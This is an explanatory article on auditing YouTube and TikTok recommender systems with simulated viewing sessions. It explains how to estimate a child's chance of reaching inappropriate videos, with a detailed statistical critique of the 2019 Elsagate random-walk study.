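# Auditing video recommendation systems with simulated sessions: estimating a child's chance of being led to inappropriate videos

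## What is being measured, and how does a simulated session measure it?

In a simulated session, a program or a researcher acts as a viewer on a video platform, chooses videos by a fixed rule, and records what the platform recommends. Outside researchers use these sessions to estimate how often platforms such as YouTube and TikTok lead children to material unsuitable for their age. The best-known estimate comes from *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019). In that study, a program clicked through YouTube at random, as a toddler might, and reached an inappropriate video in 3.5% of ten-step sessions that began from certain cartoon searches.

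That figure is a share of sessions on one part of one platform, under one definition of "inappropriate". How well it describes a child's risk depends on how closely the program behaved like a child, and on how similar YouTube's recommendations to that child would have been.

### Elsagate

In 2017 the BBC and the New York Times reported that disturbing videos that looked like children's cartoons were reaching small children on YouTube. The Times also found them on YouTube Kids, its separate app for children. The affair became known as Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Uploaders had put Elsa, Spiderman or Mickey Mouse into scenes with violence or sexual overtones, and given the videos innocent thumbnails (the still images viewers click on). Papadamou and colleagues found that such videos had hundreds of thousands of views and more likes than dislikes, and had been on the site since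 2016.

Titles and tags were of little help in identifying disturbing videos, because harmless ones used the same words. Papadamou and colleagues concluded that a guardian would have to check all the information about a video, and perhaps watch it, to be sure it was suitable. Removal was also slow. By May 2019, when the 929 videos that their annotators had labelled disturbing were on average 942 days old, 20.5% of them were offline, compared with 9.65% of the suitable ones.

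Researchers began simulating sessions to find out how often a child would reach an Elsagate video by following recommendations, without looking for one. This was much less clear than whether someone could find such a video by searching, which anyone could do.

### What a recommender does

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the videos a platform shows a viewer. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, put uploads to YouTube at 500 hours of video a minute, far too much to sort by hand.

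A recommendation system chooses videos in stages. Automated moderation blocks or demotes videos that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then selects a few hundred videos from the whole catalogue, and a ranking step scores and orders them. Several methods supply candidates in parallel. YouTube's engineers, quoted by Meßmer and Degeling, describe one that finds videos on the same topic as the current video, another that finds videos people often watch together with it, and a model that uses the viewer's history.

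Topic matching and co-viewing work the same way for every viewer and produce *aggregate recommendations*. *Personalised recommendations* also depend on what the individual viewer has watched, searched for or liked. Aggregate methods alone could plausibly have put an Elsagate video beside a real cartoon, since the two share title words and much of their audience.

On YouTube, the recommendation system's output appears in search results, in the list beside a video, in autoplay (which starts the next video automatically), on the home page, and in Shorts, an endless feed of short videos. Meßmer and Degeling treat these as separate products, each with its own objectives. Search belongs on this list because the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, defines recommender systems to include those that order search results.

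A viewer's watch history affects the home page more than the list beside a video. YouTube says the current video is the main signal for what to play next, while watch history is the main signal for the home page. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports the same pattern in test accounts, where watching 40 videos on one topic changed the home pages far more than the lists beside videos. An audit without any viewing history should therefore be more accurate for the list beside a video than for the home page.

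### YouTube, YouTube Kids and supervised accounts

A child can watch ordinary YouTube, YouTube Kids, or ordinary YouTube through a supervised account, and the available videos differ in each case.

YouTube Kids has the smallest selection. According to YouTube's *Understand your choices as a family*, parents choose among three age settings (4 and under, 5 to 8, 9 to 12) or handpick what the child may see. Software selects the app's videos from those on ordinary YouTube. YouTube says that human reviewers also check the home screen, while an algorithm chooses the search results and recommended videos. YouTube personalises recommendations here too, using the child's searches and watch history unless a parent pauses them.

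Parents can also turn search off. YouTube tells them that the child will then have access only to channels that YouTube Kids has verified, but it also says on the same page that recommended videos "always draw from the complete set of videos" in the app. These statements are hard to reconcile, so an auditor would have to test which one holds.

A supervised kid account is a parent-managed version of ordinary YouTube for children under 13, or under the relevant age in their country. YouTube switches off features including live chat, video uploads and personalised advertising. YouTube names three content settings: Explore (roughly for ages 9 and up), Explore more (13 and up) and Most of YouTube, which leaves out videos marked 18+ and some others. Google's *Understand YouTube & YouTube Kids options for your child* instead lists three levels called Older kids, Teens and Older teens. Watch and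 search history feed the recommendations here too unless a parent pauses them. According to YouTube, parents have been able to set the daily limit on the Shorts feed to zero since March 2026. For teenagers, supervision is voluntary, and they can watch everything except age-restricted videos.

Papadamou and colleagues ran their sessions on ordinary YouTube because YouTube offered no API for the Kids app. They noted that YouTube said at the time that the app excluded only age-restricted videos unless a parent changed the settings, which would have made the two catalogues much alike. YouTube now describes the app as offering a smaller selection sorted by age, so their result can't be assumed to apply to it.

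### Auditing from outside

In an algorithm audit, researchers send a system many inputs, record the outputs, and infer how the system behaves. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the idea from studies that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version of those studies, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the responses.

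Companies guard a recommender's code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers, so auditors generally cannot read it directly. Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that reading it would settle much, because a recommender's behaviour depends on both code and personal data. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. Recorded sessions do not reveal the ranking's objectives either. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a study that replayed real people's YouTube sessions, but still describes those objectives as "not observable to us".

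Auditors can collect the output in several ways. One is to query the platform's API, an interface through which programs can request data. This is easy and orderly, but the platform decides what the API returns, and the results can differ from what people see on their screens. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of Dhiraj Murthy, who used YouTube's API to trace whether searches and recommendations led to videos of the Islamic State group. He could not tell whether a viewer with an established profile would have received the same results.

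A scraping audit copies the pages themselves. Journalists at The Atlantic used this method to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. Sandvig and colleagues treated interface queries as a form of scraping, but the Ada Lovelace Institute lists the two separately. Separating them is more useful here because a scraped page is at least one that some viewer could have seen. Scraping usually leaves out personalisation too, and it often breaks the platform's terms of service.

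The auditor can use test accounts, also called sock puppets, to add a history to a simulated session. The auditor gives an account an age, a location or a viewing habit, and can then change one of these at a time and compare the results. Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts on YouTube, each on 100 videos of one political leaning. The weakness of this method is that the auditor invents the behaviour. Platforms may also recognise test accounts and treat them differently, and most platforms forbid them.

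Volunteers' own accounts have real histories. Ricks and McCrosky gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, and varied at random which of YouTube's own buttons it pressed in the background. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is more realistic than any test account can be. But they add that the volunteers kept watching and clicking as they liked, so things other than the button presses could also have changed the recommendations.

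In a data donation, people hand over records of what the platform showed them or what they watched. The German project DataSkop gathered YouTube recommendations from donors around the 2021 federal election, but its public appeals reached some kinds of users more easily than others. Researchers often cannot get a donor's complete watch history going back years.

### The four choices behind every session

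A simulated session needs a starting point, a rule for choosing the next video, a stopping point, and a definition of what counts as inappropriate. Changing any one of them can change the result.

The starting point, or seed, may be a search term, a video, or the home page of a new account. Papadamou and colleagues used search terms and picked one of the top ten results at random. Some terms came from titles users had posted in a Reddit forum about Elsagate. For one set of terms, they first removed the offensive words so that they would not be searching directly for inappropriate videos.

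Their program started from the seed and picked one recommendation at random, then another from the list beside that video, and so on. This is a random walk, and each step is a hop. A program could instead take the top recommendation every time, which is roughly what happens when a child leaves autoplay on. Liu and colleagues' test accounts built up a history by watching videos from a prepared list, without following recommendations.

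Papadamou and colleagues ended each walk after ten hops. Liu and colleagues had each account watch 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each. A percentage for ten hops can't be compared directly with one for forty, because a longer session has more chances to encounter an inappropriate video, and one that appears early still counts at the end.

Papadamou and colleagues called a video "inappropriate" if it was either "disturbing" or "restricted", two labels they based on American film ratings. A video aimed at toddlers (children aged 1 to 5) was "disturbing" if it deserved a PG (parental guidance) rating or anything stricter, for example because it contained sexual hints, children hitting each other, horror sounds or frightening injections. A video not aimed at toddlers was "restricted" only if it was unfit for anyone under 17. A PG-13 music video for teenagers therefore counted as appropriate,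 even when the simulated toddler reached it, but a nursery rhyme with similar content counted as disturbing.

YouTube uses different criteria from the study's. Its Explore setting, for viewers of about 9 and over, allows infrequent mild swearing and romantic themes. The same cartoon could be acceptable in a supervised account and classed as disturbing in the study without either judgment being wrong.

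### Four shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose a platform has 2,000 videos, 100 of them inappropriate. Over a month, ten children each open its short-video feed ten times and watch ten videos each time, so the feed shows 1,000 videos over 100 sessions. Twelve of the 1,000 are inappropriate. These appear in eight sessions, four with one inappropriate video and four with two, and those eight sessions belong to three of the children.

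| Share of | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue | 100 of 2,000 videos | 5% |
| Recommendations shown | 12 of 1,000 videos | 1.2% |
| Sessions | 8 of 100 sessions | 8% |
| Children | 3 of 10 children | 30% |

The 1.2% is a harm rate, the share of videos shown that are inappropriate. It is lower than the catalogue's 5% because this feed mostly avoids inappropriate videos. The 8% estimates the exposure probability, the chance that a session contains at least one inappropriate video. It is higher than the harm rate because a session counts as exposed after just one inappropriate video. The share of children exposed depends on how the eight exposed sessions are divided among them. It would be 10% if one child had all eight, and 80% if eight children had one each. Every other row would stay the same.

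In a feed, the recommended video plays immediately. Next to an ordinary video, the viewer sees a list of recommendations and picks from it, so an inappropriate video may be recommended without anyone playing it. Papadamou and colleagues counted only the videos that the simulated walk landed on.

Their results include three of the four shares, or something close to them. Their classifier, a program trained to label videos, flagged 1.05% of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos in their collection. That resembles a catalogue share, though the collection only included videos within three hops of its seeds. On the walks, the classifier flagged 338 videos and did not flag 176,619, a harm rate of about 0.2%. The 3.5% figure is the share of walks for one group of search terms.

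The study does not estimate the share of children who encounter inappropriate videos. Papadamou and colleagues nevertheless present the 3.5% as the chance that a toddler following recommendations will encounter one, and their abstract calls young children "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. The walks don't show how many sessions a toddler has in a month, or whether the bad sessions fall repeatedly on the same few toddlers.

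## How do repeated sessions yield a probability?

An auditor can treat a share of walks, such as the 3.5% that Papadamou and colleagues report, as a probability only after defining the chance it estimates.

For a given seed, rule for choosing videos and number of hops k, the exposure probability is the chance that a walk lands on an inappropriate video (a "hit") within k hops. If T is the hop of the first hit, this probability is P(T ≤ k).

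Mathematicians call T a hitting time. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022) used hitting times to study how viewers get stuck among extremist videos in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*. In their model, each video is a point with arrows to the videos recommended beside it, and each arrow has a probability that a viewer follows it. A session is a random walk along the arrows. They studied how long a walk takes to get from a harmful video to a neutral one. An audit for children can use the same mathematics to study walks from a neutral video to a harmful one.

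Auditors who start from a search must also decide whether opening the first video from the search results counts as a hop. If it does, the estimated probability reflects inappropriate search results as well as inappropriate recommendations.

The exposure probability ignores everything after the first inappropriate video in a session. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) instead gives each video a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores over the whole session. This total is the better measure if repeated exposure causes the harm, but the exposure probability is easier to explain to a parent.

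### Counting walks

The simplest estimator is the share of walks with at least one hit. Papadamou and colleagues ran 100 walks for each search term and computed this share for each group of terms.

*How over is it?* (2020) applied the same estimator to videos linked to incels, an online community of self-described involuntarily celibate men in which misogyny is common. The study ran 1,000 five-hop walks from each kind of starting video. It reported the share of walks with a hit separately from the share of incel-related videos among all videos encountered. On a graph built from random videos shared on Reddit, 6.3% of walks from unrelated videos had a hit, compared with 36.5% of walks from incel-related videos.

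A second way to calculate the exposure probability goes hop by hop. Let h₁ be the chance of a hit at the first hop, h₂ the chance of a hit at the second hop for a walk that was clean after the first, and so on. Statisticians call each of these a discrete-time hazard. A walk is clean after k hops only if it got past every one of them, so

P(T ≤ k) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ), or 1 − ∏(1 − hᵢ) for short.

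*Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* gives the same product for the chance that a patient goes several periods without an event. The hops don't have to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on the event not having happened earlier.

To estimate the hazard at a hop, the auditor divides the number of first hits at that hop by the number of walks that were still clean before it. In an invented audit of 1,000 walks, 20 have a hit at the first hop and another two have their first hit at the second. The hazards are 20/1,000 and 2/980. The product formula gives 1 − (980/1,000)(978/980), or 2.2%, the same as dividing the 22 walks with a hit by all 1,000. The two methods always agree when every walk runs its full length, but the hop-by-hop method also shows when in the session the risk occurs.

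### The two-state chain

The simplest model assumes that the hazard, h, is the same at every hop. A walk is in one of two states, "clean so far" or "hit". At each hop, a clean walk moves to "hit" with probability h and stays clean with probability 1 − h. A walk that has reached "hit" stays there, since later videos can't undo the exposure. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one.

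After one hop the walk is clean with probability 1 − h, after two hops with probability (1 − h)², and after k hops with probability (1 − h)ᵏ. The exposure probability is therefore 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ. With an invented hazard of 0.5%, the chance of a clean ten-hop walk is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, and the exposure probability is 4.9%. Adding 0.5% ten times gives nearly the same result, 5%. Over 100 hops, addition gives 50% but the formula gives 39%, because addition counts a walk once for every hit it contains.

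It is tempting to run the formula backwards, working out h from a ten-hop result and using it to predict a longer session. Two invented patterns of risk show the trouble with this:

| Invented hazard | Exposure in 10 hops | Exposure in 50 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 2% at the first hop, 0.2% at each later hop | 3.7% | 11% |
| 0.38% at every hop | 3.7% | 17% |

An auditor can't distinguish these patterns from a ten-hop total, so extrapolating requires the result at every hop. Papadamou and colleagues plotted theirs, and most of the inappropriate videos appeared early, many at the first hop. A constant hazard fitted to their ten-hop figure would probably exaggerate the risk of a long session. Even with the full curve, any estimate beyond the tenth hop assumes that later hops resemble the last few measured.

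*How over is it?* contains enough data to test the two-state chain. On the Reddit graph, a random recommendation beside an unrelated video led to an incel-related one 1.5% of the time. At that constant rate, the chain predicts that 7.3% of five-hop walks will reach an incel-related video. The observed share was 6.3%, a difference that chance could explain. On a second graph, built from videos shared in incel forums, the rate was 2.9% per recommendation. The chain predicts about 14% for that graph, but only 10.8% of the walks reached an incel-related video.

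One likely reason is that the chain treats all clean videos alike, although some have several inappropriate neighbours and others have none within many hops. Walks that start near inappropriate videos tend to hit one early. Those still clean after a few hops are mostly in safer parts of the graph, so the hazard falls.

An exact calculation must treat each clean video separately. The matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving from each clean video to each other clean one. If some of a video's recommendations are inappropriate, its row in Q adds up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance of a hit at the next hop. The starting video's row in Q^k adds up to the chance that a walk is still clean after k hops. If every row of Q has the same shortfall, the calculation reduces to the two-state chain.

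The same unevenness explains a more alarming result in *How over is it?* The chance that the next video was incel-related was 2.1% after one such video and 17.7% after five in a row. The study's simulated walks ran on a stored graph, collected without any viewing history, so the recommendations depended only on the current video. The rise therefore can't be a response to what the simulated viewer had watched, although the study concludes that YouTube recommends such videos with increasing frequency to people who keep watching them. A walk is likely to meet five in a row only in a part of the graph where incel-related videos are common, and its next video comes from that same part.

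On a real account, watch history could also matter. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) presents a simple model in which the chance that the platform recommends a category depends on how many videos from that category the viewer has already watched.

A fixed number of hops is another simplification. Coupette and colleagues let the viewer stop after any video with a set probability, and tried 5%, 10% and 20%, which give average sessions of 20, ten and five videos. Varying the session length this way makes little difference when the risk is low. With a 10% chance of stopping and the invented hazard of 0.5%, 4.3% of sessions have a hit, against 4.4% for a fixed session of the same average length (a clean first video and nine hops). With a hazard of 5%, the gap widens to 31% against 37%, because very long sessions add little once a hit is almost certain, while very short ones still bring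 the average down.

### Sampling error

If an auditor repeated the same walks, the percentage with a hit would be slightly different. For n independent walks and a true rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In a hypothetical audit with 100 walks from each of 50 search terms, if 3% of the 5,000 walks had a hit, this margin would be about ±0.5 percentage points.

But walks from the same search term resemble each other because they start from the same few search results and pass through many of the same recommendation lists. One inappropriate video near the top of the results for one term could produce a dozen hits, while another term might produce none in 100 walks.

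Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives this factor as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how alike its members are. Here, ρ is 0 if walks from one term are no more alike than walks from different terms, and 1 if all walks from the same term have the same outcome.

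In the invented audit, m is 100. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 5.95, about 2.4, which widens it to ±1.2 percentage points. The 5,000 walks therefore give the same precision as about 840 independent walks.

A ρ of 0.05 is a guess, though not an extreme one. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice fall between 0 and 0.20, though the full range is very wide. If ρ were 0.20, the margin would be ±2.2 points, not much less than the 3%.

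More walks from the same terms hardly help. With ρ at 0.05, doubling the walks to 200 per term narrows the margin from ±1.2 to ±1.1 points. Spreading the original 5,000 walks over 500 terms, ten from each, would narrow the margin to ±0.6 points.

Videos are clustered by test account too, since each account has its own feed. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), a language model judged fewer than 10% of the videos harmful on most of the accounts that only scrolled, but about 14% and 25% on two of the accounts registered as young people. Pooling all the videos and treating them as independent would hide how much the result depended on which accounts were in the audit.

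Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They used three accounts for each combination of country and age, and recalculated their margins of error by randomly drawing accounts first and then videos. The margins typically did not change, but in the smallest groups they grew by up to 1.85 times. This is mildly reassuring about TikTok accounts that behave identically. However, three accounts are very few for judging how much accounts vary, and the check covered only the sessions that included searches for harmful material.

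An audit may also find no hits. If every walk has a chance p of a hit, the probability of no hits in n independent walks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after zero hits in n walks, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three". For example, an audit with no hits in 300 walks would have an upper limit of about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that people reviewing drug trials use the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns them against concluding from zero events that a drug does not cause the effect.

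The rule also assumes that the walks are independent. If those 300 walks came from only three search terms, a ρ of 0.05 would make them equivalent to about 50 independent walks, and the upper limit would be nearer 6%. The auditor would have to take ρ from another source, because an audit without hits can't show how hits cluster.

### Which sessions the percentage describes

These margins measure only how much the result might vary for a given kind of seed. They don't account for the choice of seeds, and a different kind may have a different exposure probability.

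An overall exposure probability is an average of the probabilities for each seed, weighted by the share of sessions that start from that seed. Papadamou and colleagues ran 100 walks from every search term, so a subject's weight depended on how many terms they had listed for it. Their Elsa and Spiderman group had 24 terms, and their Peppa Pig group had nine. Children may search for Peppa Pig more often than for Elsa and Spiderman, but the averages don't reflect that.

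The weights matter because the groups had different hit rates: 3.2% of walks from the Elsa and Spiderman terms had a hit, compared with 0.5% of walks from a group of other cartoons. For a hypothetical child who starts half of all sessions from each group, the weighted average is about 1.9%. If only a tenth of the sessions start from Elsa and Spiderman, the average falls to 0.8%, even though the platform's settings and recommendations are the same.

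An equally weighted average describes someone who picks a search term at random from the researchers' list. To describe children in general, auditors would need to know what children search for and how often. They could then reweight the existing walks without running new ones, provided the audit reported its results for each term.

### Which recommendation the walk follows

If one of the ten recommendations listed beside a video is inappropriate, a random walk has a 10% chance of picking it, whatever its position in the list.

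Real viewers favour the top of a list. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) compared clicks on ten million recommendations of academic articles, some of which the system had shuffled at random. People clicked the top positions more often regardless of relevance. The effect may differ in size for toddlers, since these were readers of research papers. But Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, also had to correct for selection bias in user feedback when they built a ranking system for a large video platform.

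Fabbri and colleagues account for this by making the chance of a click depend on rank. In an invented example where the chance is proportional to 1 divided by the rank, an inappropriate video at the top of a list of ten gets 34% of the clicks, and one at the bottom gets 3.4%. With autoplay, the chance is 100% for the first position and zero for the rest. Whether random choice overstates or understates the risk depends on where the inappropriate videos tend to rank, which auditors can record with little extra work.

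Some audits follow a fixed trail. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) used automated test accounts that followed the "up next" recommendations from a seed video. Repeating such a trail adds much less information than repeating a random walk. If the recommendations don't change between runs, 100 autoplay walks from one video are all the same walk, so ρ is 1 and only new seeds or new accounts add information.

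### Walks and crawls

An exhaustive crawl collects every recommendation within a certain number of hops of the seed video, instead of sampling paths. With ten recommendations per video, a three-hop crawl collects up to 10 + 100 + 1,000 videos from each seed. At ten hops, the last step alone could reach ten billion, so crawls have to stay shallow.

In practice the lists overlap heavily. Papadamou and colleagues crawled three hops from 1,074 Elsagate-related seeds and collected 232,263 recommended videos, about 216 per seed. They then ran live random walks because they doubted that results from three hops around their own seeds would hold for YouTube as a whole.

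A crawl counts the videos a viewer could reach but doesn't measure how likely the viewer is to reach them. *Tubes & Bubbles* (2020) measured both for YouTube, using walks of length 20, and found that seeds whose average walk was more varied tended to have fewer videos in the graph around them.

Suppose a three-hop crawl finds exactly one inappropriate video, at the third hop. If only one of the 100 videos at the second hop recommends it, a random walk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. If all 100 recommend it, the chance is 1 in 10. The share of inappropriate videos in the crawl is the same in both cases.

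An auditor who has crawled and stored the whole graph can use the matrix Q to calculate exposure probabilities directly, without the sampling error of random walks. The auditor can do this for any rule for choosing the next video, from uniform choice to autoplay.

A walk simulated on crawled data cannot follow recommendations to videos outside the crawl. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), more than 75% of the video recommendations led to videos that the study had not tracked. Its simulated viewer chose only among the rest, so the walk describes someone who never leaves the collected channels. Suppose 4% of the tracked recommendations led to inappropriate videos and none of the others did. The walk would use a hazard of 4%, but the hazard for someone free to click any recommendation would be 1% or less.

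The larger graph in *How over is it?* also has gaps. The study collected up to ten recommendations per video but kept only videos with a transcript, and the finished graph has about three recommendations per video. A live walk avoids these gaps because the program reads the current list each time it opens a video, but the auditor can't go back and see where another choice would have led.

### Time to first harm

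Some audits report how long it took for a harmful video to appear. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) found that on YouTube accounts registered to 13-year-olds, videos the researchers judged harmful appeared within an average of 3 minutes 6 seconds of passive scrolling. This is the hitting time T, measured in minutes instead of hops.

Minutes are easier to picture than hops, but they depend on how quickly the account moves through the feed. In TikTok tests for *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, liked each video about body image or mental health, watched it for ten seconds, and immediately swiped past everything else. A child who watches most videos to the end would see far fewer in the same time. Counting videos until the first harmful one removes this difference,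 and an auditor with a recording can report both the count and the time.

When a session ends without a harmful video, the auditor knows only that the first one would have appeared later. Statisticians call such observations censored. Suppose that in ten half-hour sessions, the first harmful video appears after 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes in four sessions, and the other six have none. Averaging only the four times gives 5 minutes, which is too low because it leaves out the six sessions without a harmful video. Counting those six as 30 minutes each gives an average of 20, which is still too low because their true times are longer than 30 minutes. An accurate summary is that 40% of sessions had a harmful video within half an hour and that the median time to the first one is more than 30 minutes.

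Censoring also affects the estimated exposure probability when walks end early, for example because the program crashes. Suppose 100 walks are each meant to run for ten hops. Four have a hit in the first five hops, 46 break off after the fifth hop without a hit, and 50 continue, of which two have a hit later. Dividing all six hits by 100 gives 6%, which assumes the broken walks would have stayed clean. Excluding the broken walks gives 6 in 54, or 11%, but ignores the five clean hops each of them completed.

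The product formula uses each walk for as long as it lasted and gives 1 − (96/100)(48/50), or 7.8%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when they lose touch with some of their patients. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* notes that the simple proportion is still by far the most common estimator in drug safety reports, although it does not deal properly with censoring. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that walks break off for reasons unrelated to the risk. A program that stops whenever a video requires proof of age would violate this assumption, because those walks were probably about to have a hit.

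A headline may also give the shortest time among several accounts. CCDH ran eight accounts for 30 minutes each and reported that TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content within 8 minutes. According to The Independent's *TikTok ‘pushing harmful content into teenagers’ feeds’, study says*, each of those times came from one account.

The shortest time to a first hit falls as the auditor adds accounts, so an organisation could get a more alarming result without any change in the platform. If each of n accounts has a chance h of its first hit in a given minute, the chance that at least one of them has a hit in that minute is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If h were 5%, an invented figure, the wait for a single account would average 20 minutes, and about a fifth of accounts would go half an hour without a hit. The shortest wait would average three minutes among eight accounts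 and just over one minute among forty.

The shortest time recorded shows that the platform can deliver such a video that quickly to a new account, which may be all that a campaign or a regulator needs to know, but it does not show how long the wait typically is. Amnesty International gave a range instead when it ran three TikTok accounts by hand as 13-year-olds in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, rewatching the mental health videos that appeared. Between 3 and 20 minutes in, more than half of the videos in the feed were about mental health struggles. With so few accounts, an auditor could publish the time for every session and list those in which nothing happened.

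## What have simulated sessions found for young children on YouTube?

The fullest evidence about toddlers comes from Papadamou and colleagues, who collected it in 2018 and 2019, so it describes YouTube as it was then. They estimated the risk of a toddler being led to inappropriate videos using both a stored crawl and live random walks, and the estimate from the crawl was about twice as high.

### The videos and their labels

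Papadamou and colleagues needed many inappropriate videos to train a classifier, so they started with r/ElsaGate, a Reddit forum where people complained about disturbing children's videos. They took 64 search terms from the forum, including "spiderman kiss elsa" and "minnie mickey pregnancy", and collected the first 30 results for each through YouTube's API. They also added the videos of 33 channels that forum users had named. This gave them 1,074 seed videos, which they call Elsagate-related.

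The team took 83 milder search terms, such as "tom and jerry episode" and "learn colors for kids", from another forum, which lists full cartoons available on YouTube. These gave 2,342 "other child-related" seeds. For comparison, the team also collected 8,391 random videos and 500 popular in five countries in November 2018. After removing overlaps, they had 12,097 seeds. The three-hop crawl from these seeds, which took the top ten recommendations each time, added about 844,000 videos.

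Two of the study's authors labelled about 5,000 videos, and one of 76 undergraduates gave each video a third label. The choices were "disturbing", "restricted", "suitable" (harmless and made for toddlers) and "irrelevant" (acceptable but made for someone older, such as a Minecraft video). Agreement among the three labellers, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The two authors' agreement with each other was 0.69. The team used the majority label and dropped the 4% of videos that got three different labels. That left 4,797 videos: 1,513 suitable, 929 disturbing, 419 restricted and 1,936 irrelevant.

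These counts don't measure how common disturbing videos were on YouTube, because the team deliberately included every Elsagate-related seed and 500 videos that YouTube had already age-restricted.

The classifier was a neural network that used a video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics such as views and likes, but not its footage. Its accuracy on the four labels was only 64%, and it reached 63.6% with the thumbnail alone. Papadamou and colleagues therefore merged the labels into two, "appropriate" (suitable or irrelevant) and "inappropriate". On this easier task, its accuracy was 84.3%.

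### What the crawl found

The team ran the two-label classifier on the whole collection, then counted how often a recommendation led from one kind of video to the other. They used those counts to calculate the percentages in the last two columns.

| Group | Videos flagged as inappropriate | Inappropriate recommendations beside appropriate videos | Inappropriate recommendations beside inappropriate videos |
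|---|---|---|---|
| Elsagate-related | 1.05% | 0.64% (5,951 of 923,270) | 3.3% (478 of 14,680) |
| Other child-related | 0.45% | 0.26% (1,681 of 650,087) | 4.5% (72 of 1,614) |
| Random | 0.72% | 0.53% (7,014 of 1,326,532) | 9.5% (831 of 8,777) |
| Popular | 0.25% | 0.18% (64 of 34,828) | 0% (0 of 246) |

Papadamou and colleagues concluded that a parent who searches with simple toddler-oriented terms and casually picks from the recommendations is likely to expose a child to inappropriate videos. Given their counts, "likely" is hard to defend for a single sitting. At 0.26% per click, it would take about 270 clicks to have an even chance of reaching an inappropriate video, and at the Elsagate-related rate it would take a little over 100.

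In the Elsagate-related group, a recommendation was five times as likely to be inappropriate if the current video was, and in the other child-related group 17 times as likely. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) covers four studies of YouTube recommendations and content unsafe for children. It describes a similar result from one of them, in which steps from safe to unsafe videos were rare but steps from one unsafe video to another were common. In the toddler data, steps from one inappropriate video to another were uncommon. More than 95% of the recommendations beside an inappropriate children's video led to an appropriate one, so a toddler clicking at random would usually have reached an appropriate video at the next click.

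The table also shows that the classifier flagged a larger share of the random group than of the other child-related group, which is unsurprising because much of YouTube is for adults. In the Elsagate-related group, flagged videos made up 1.05% of the videos, but only 0.69% of all recommendations led to one. This is partly because some flagged videos were seeds, which were collected because someone on Reddit had complained about them, whether or not YouTube was recommending them.

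### What the live walks found

The live walks started from search terms in three lists: the original Elsagate terms, the 83 cartoon terms, and a "sanitized" list. There were 100 walks of ten hops for each term. The sanitized list was the Elsagate terms with every word that appeared in a dictionary of inappropriate words deleted. The 3.5% figure is for walks from the sanitized list, while 1.3% of walks from the cartoon terms had a hit.

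Deleting the rude words did not make these searches typical of toddlers. If the dictionary contained "kiss", for example, "spiderman kiss elsa" would become "spiderman elsa". Spiderman and Elsa belong to different franchises, so someone who searches for both is mostly asking for unofficial videos, which is where the inappropriate content was. The sanitised terms are a reasonable test of whether an innocent search for the characters most common in Elsagate videos was risky. For a child who searched for *Tom and Jerry*, 1.3% is the better estimate.

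Papadamou and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group the terms by subject. With 100 walks per term, it is easy to work out roughly how many walks lie behind each percentage:

| Group of search terms | Terms | Walks with a hit | Approximate number of walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa and Spiderman | 24 | 3.2% | 77 of 2,400 |
| Peppa Pig | 9 | 2.9% | 26 of 900 |
| Finger family (a nursery song) | 6 | 1.0% | 6 of 600 |
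| Other cartoons | 11 | 0.5% | 5 or 6 of 1,100 |

The last two rows depend on about half a dozen walks each, and a single badly placed video could account for most of them. The difference between Elsa and Peppa Pig is too small to be meaningful. The difference between those two groups and the ordinary cartoons is more credible, though the walks are less independent than their number suggests. The 64 Elsagate terms could have returned 1,920 search results but produced only 893 different seed videos, presumably because many terms returned the same videos.

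None of the groups reaches the headline figure of 3.5%. The clustering presumably mixed the sanitised Elsagate terms with milder ones, so the groups can't be treated as a breakdown of that figure.

### The first hop

Most of the inappropriate videos in the simulated sessions appeared early, which gives little support to the common view that recommendations lead a child gradually from a harmless cartoon to something worse.

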